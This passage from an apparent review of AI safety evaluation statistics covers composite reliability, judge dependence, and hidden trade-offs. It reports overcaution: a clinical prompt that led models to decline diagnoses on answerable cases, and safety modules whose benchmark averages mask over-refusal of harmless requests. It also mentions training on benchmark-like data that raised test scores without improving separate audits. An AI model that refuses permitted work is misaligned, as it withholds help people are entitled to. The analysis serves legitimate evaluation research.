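Much of the loss on the other multiple-choice benchmarks occurs because the map-reduce calls that answer the separate parts of a question rarely see the answer options. Gringras tested a version that gives every call the options, using 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA items and five models. Of the 1,000 answers in each condition, 854 were safe without a scaffold, 681 with ordinary map-reduce and 784 with the options restored. Restoring them recovered 103 of the 173 lost safe answers, though none for Llama 4. The loss is real for anyone who uses this scaffold on multiple-choice questions, but because scores depend so much on question format, it is weak evidence that the scaffold makes models less safe in other settings.

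### A composite with a reliability of 0.25

Gringras also asked whether the average over all benchmarks and scaffolds ranks models reliably. The measure, called a generalisability coefficient, is

G = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance)

The first variance measures how much the models' average scores would differ across a huge number of similar benchmarks and scaffolds. The error variance measures how much the choice of these four benchmarks and four setups (three scaffolds and direct answers) disturbs the comparison. A G of 1 would mean the choice makes no difference. If G is 0.25, the models' average scores from two separate selections of benchmarks and scaffolds would have an expected correlation of only about 0.25.

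The estimate of G is 0.251. Gringras puts the variance between models at about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. Together, these imply an error standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Most of this error comes from models ranking differently on different benchmarks.

The 95% interval for G runs from 0, where the composite would give no information about how the models rank on similar tests, to 0.879, where a new selection of tests would produce almost the same ranking. The interval is so wide mainly because it comes from resampling only five models, since Gemini had no valid sycophancy data. About 18% of the resamples gave a value above 0.70.

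The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of analysis. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and to 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini, and it is 0 for the data before exclusions. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the composite is reliable. Nobody yet has good evidence that it is, and a developer who wants to base a release decision on one number needs that evidence. Gringras projects a G of 0.51 for a study with 12 benchmarks and eight setups.

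This coefficient applies to comparisons between models. A scaffold can have a consistent effect even if the composite ranks models poorly, so its effects need a separate check. In a random-effects model, the critic's true effects have an estimated standard deviation of 4.8 points across benchmarks. The mean effect is −0.5 points with a standard error of 2.4, so four benchmarks are too few to tell whether the critic would help or hurt on average across similar ones.

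### A clinical prompt that reduced overconfidence and correct diagnoses

Safety interventions can make a model worse in ways that the main safety metric cannot detect. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt that tells a model to list the evidence it has and lacks, and to avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment plan if the evidence is insufficient. Four models each answered 300 medical questions with an ordinary prompt and with this one.

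The main metric was unsafe overconfidence, which means giving a definite answer without enough evidence and without acknowledging the gap. It fell from 592 of 1,200 answers to 296. In 348 pairs the new prompt made an unsafe answer safe, and in 52 it did the reverse. The gain is (348 − 52)/1,200, or 24.7 points, with a standard error of

√(400 − 296²/1,200)/1,200 = 1.5 points

The same prompt made the models less useful on questions they could answer. On 330 pairs of answers to cases with complete information, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, and the share of answers that declined to give a diagnosis rose from 12.7% to 46.4%. The main metric counts declining as safe, so a model that never diagnosed anyone would score well on it.

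The effects on these two metrics can be tested for equality even without the numbers of diagnoses gained and lost. Correct diagnoses fell from 265 to 166, a net loss of 99. The standard error of this effect is smallest, at 2.5 points, if no incorrect diagnosis became correct. It is largest, at 4.3 points, if all 65 diagnoses that were incorrect with the ordinary prompt became correct and 164 correct ones were lost. The two effects differ by 24.7 + 30.0 = 54.7 points. Their errors may be correlated, because some cases may appear in both analyses, but the standard error of the difference cannot exceed the sum of the two standard errors, 1.5 + 4.3 = 5.8 points. The z-value is therefore at least 9.4, and the effects are clearly unequal.

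Afrasyab tested for overall benefit on the safety metric and reported the loss of correct diagnoses separately. The study's own equality test compares models, and it rejects equal effects on overconfidence (Wald statistic 52.2). The trade-off also varies between models:

| Model | Reduction in unsafe overconfidence (points) | Change in correct diagnoses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3 | −2 |
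| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.0 | −7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.0 | −58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.3 | −10 |

The unweighted average of the four models' changes in diagnosis is −19 points, but the pooled headline figure is −30. The pooled drop can be that large only if Gemini supplied between 42% and 50% of the 330 pairs, so it partly reflects how many cases came from each model. Afrasyab describes Gemini's safety gain as small, although it was the second largest of the four.

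The three source datasets also allow an equality test, this time of the same safety metric on different questions. The reductions in overconfidence were 31.3 points on Real-POCQi, which contains physicians' questions, 19.9 on HealthBench and 16.9 on MedRBench. Their published intervals imply standard errors of 2.0, 3.1 and 2.9, and the weighted average is 24.9. This gives

Q = (6.4/2.0)² + (−5.0/3.1)² + (−8.0/2.9)² ≈ 20

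on two degrees of freedom, where the threshold is 5.99.

Some of the difference in effects here was intended, because the prompt was supposed to reduce definite answers when information is missing and leave complete cases alone. Overconfidence fell by 31.6 points on questions from which researchers had removed clinical details, but by only 6.7 points on complete cases, where the 95% interval includes zero. Only MedRBench included complete cases, which helps explain why its average effect was smaller.

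### How the choice of judge changed the result

The 24.7-point gain is based on scores from GPT-5.4-nano, the judge that Afrasyab chose in advance. Claude Sonnet 5's scores for the same pairs of answers showed a gain of only 13.1 points. Of the 3,534 answers that both models judged, GPT-5.4-nano alone labelled 1,147 unsafe, and Sonnet alone labelled 15.

Physicians who did not know the judges' labels mostly agreed with Sonnet. In one review, two physicians assessed 46 answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had labelled unsafe, and they agreed with Sonnet on all of them. In another, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six answers that most physicians considered unsafe, but it labelled only 55% of the safe answers as safe.

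If Sonnet's 13.1-point gain is correct, GPT-5.4-nano must have flagged safe answers more often with the ordinary prompt than with the new one, which inflated the gain it measured. Being equally strict with both prompts would have shrunk the gain. A judge that caught every unsafe answer but also flagged 45% of safe ones would still flag 45% of the answers that became safe, so it would measure only 55% of the true gain. That would be about 7 points, whereas GPT-5.4-nano measured 24.7.

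Some of the measured improvement still reflects a real change in behaviour, because the response format alone does not explain it. In a control experiment, three prompts asked for the same four section headings but gave different instructions. The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, rated 79.8% of responses unsafe when the prompt said to commit to an answer, compared with 37.7% for a neutral instruction and 22.9% for the safety prompt.

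The sign of an effect can depend on which model judges the answers. In an exploratory test with contradictory evidence, the safety prompt seemed to make Gemini more overconfident when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge and less overconfident when Sonnet was. Afrasyab therefore does not treat the apparent harm as real. The finding that correct diagnoses were lost also rests on one judge, and physicians have not checked it.

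### Safety averages that hide over-refusal

In *SafeRI*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid unnecessary changes to a model's behaviour. Their method adds a small trained module to a model that processes images and text. A detector switches the module on when the answer seems about to become unsafe and off once the risk has passed. They compared this with leaving the same module on all the time.

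They report that the safety average over five benchmarks rose on all four models they tested, which shows an overall benefit. The table lists the percentage-point changes that make up some of these averages. SPA-VL, AdvBench and HADES contain harmful requests, while XSTest and MSSBench include both situations where the model should help and situations where it should not.

| Benchmark | SafeRI, Qwen3.5-9B | SafeRI, Llama 3.2 Vision | Always on, Qwen3.5-9B | Always on, Qwen3.5-2B |
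|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | +3.78 | +3.02 | +4.53 | +3.02 |
| AdvBench | −0.20 | +2.77 | 0.00 | +1.15 |
| HADES | +3.42 | −0.19 | +5.11 | +3.60 |
| XSTest | 0.00 | −4.06 | −9.17 | −18.45 |
| MSSBench | +4.59 | +2.39 | +13.79 | +1.38 |
| Average | +2.32 | +0.78 | +2.85 | −1.86 |

On Llama, the average gain of 0.78 points includes a loss of about 4 points on XSTest. On the larger Qwen model, the average is higher with the module on, even though the module lowered the XSTest score by 9 points. Harmless situations have only about a fifth of the total weight, because three of the five benchmarks contain only harmful requests.

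Ma and colleagues report how much two models' average scores vary between training runs, but a proper test of whether the effects are equal needs standard errors for each benchmark. On XSTest's 450 prompts, Llama's drop in score would have a z-value of about −1.8 if the results before and after the intervention were unrelated, and about −4.4 if no prompt improved. Publishing the numbers of prompts gained and lost would settle whether the drop is significant.

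Equal gains of any useful size were impossible anyway, because the larger Qwen model already scored 99.62% on AdvBench.

The averages for general ability also hide differences between benchmarks, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. On the smallest Qwen model, SafeRI raised the average of three benchmarks by 1.16 points. MMBench rose by 9.0 points, but MM-Vet fell by 4.6 and BLINK by 0.9.

The choice of settings may also make the method's gains look larger than they would be on new tests. Ma and colleagues tried several thresholds for switching the module on and chose 0.8, which gave the best average on five benchmarks, four of which are also in the safety suite. The average was 1.46 points above the original model's at a threshold of 0.8 and 0.45 points below it at 0.7. Choosing the setting on one set of benchmarks and reporting results on another would avoid this problem.

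### Gains on the test and gains elsewhere

A similar problem arises if the training data resemble the benchmark. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried ways to reduce misbehaviour in older Claude models. Training on cases like those in one of their tests improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a task less like the test, still cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

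This study in effect tests whether a benefit on one metric extends to others. Training on near-copies of a benchmark may directly affect only that metric, without changing the trait the metrics share. A pooled test can't detect this if every benchmark in the suite resembles the training data. Audits that the training did not target provide better evidence, and a developer should report them separately.

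Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, trained models on safety and general reasoning together before the usual instruction tuning, then evaluated them on nine safety and nine general benchmarks. They left two benchmarks in each group out of their main averages because those four shared sources with the training data.

On the remaining benchmarks, the average rate of successful attacks on the largest Qwen3 model fell from 25.4% to 4.9%, and the average general score rose from 70.3% to 77.1%. These averages support a claim of overall benefit within each group. But all nine safety benchmarks contain harmful requests or jailbreaks, and none of the general ones tests whether the model refuses harmless requests, so even perfect scores on all 18 would not rule out over-refusal.

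### Human feedback and five kinds of trustworthiness

The same mixture of gains and losses appeared in an earlier study of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models to produce answers that people prefer. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the average changes relative to the scores before training.

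| Aspect | What the test measures | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Failing to recognise wrong actions | 31% lower (better) |
| Toxicity | Producing offensive text | Negligible |
| Privacy | Revealing information the user asked to keep private | 12% higher (worse) |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 25% lower (worse) |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreeing with stereotypes | 150% higher (worse) |

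Li and colleagues examined each aspect separately instead of pooling them. The training improved one metric and worsened another, which rules out equal effects. The rate of missed wrong actions fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with one training method and to 40.3% with another, an improvement of at least 16.5 points. The bias score worsened by more than 40 points, rising from below 40% to above 80%.

Upper bounds on the standard errors are enough to test whether the effects are equal. The change on any item lies between −1 and +1, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 1. The ethics test has 983 items, so its standard error is at most 1/√983, or 3.2 points. The bias test has 1,152 statements, made up of three wordings of each of 384 stereotypes. If each stereotype counts as one unit, the standard error is at most 1/√384, or 5.1 points. The effects differ by at least 56.5 points, with a standard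 error of at most √(3.2² + 5.1²) = 6.0, so the z-value is at least 9.4.

Opposite effects on these two metrics could have a single cause. In the bias test, the model is asked whether it agrees with a stereotype, and "yes" counts as biased. In the ethics test, it is asked whether an action is morally wrong, and "yes" is always correct because every item describes a wrong action. A model that became more inclined to answer "yes" would improve on ethics and get worse on bias without any change in its moral judgement. Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains the rise in bias. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would help distinguish better judgement from a greater tendency to answer "yes".

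The results come from small models, and the training data were not chosen to improve all five aspects. Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger models but did not test any. Later experiments suggest that the pattern depends on the intervention. The truthfulness training that Mahmoud and colleagues tested also weakened refusals, but Zhao and colleagues improved both the average safety score and the average general score on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Part of the general improvement may come from learning to answer in the expected format, because the original models had not been trained to follow instructions.
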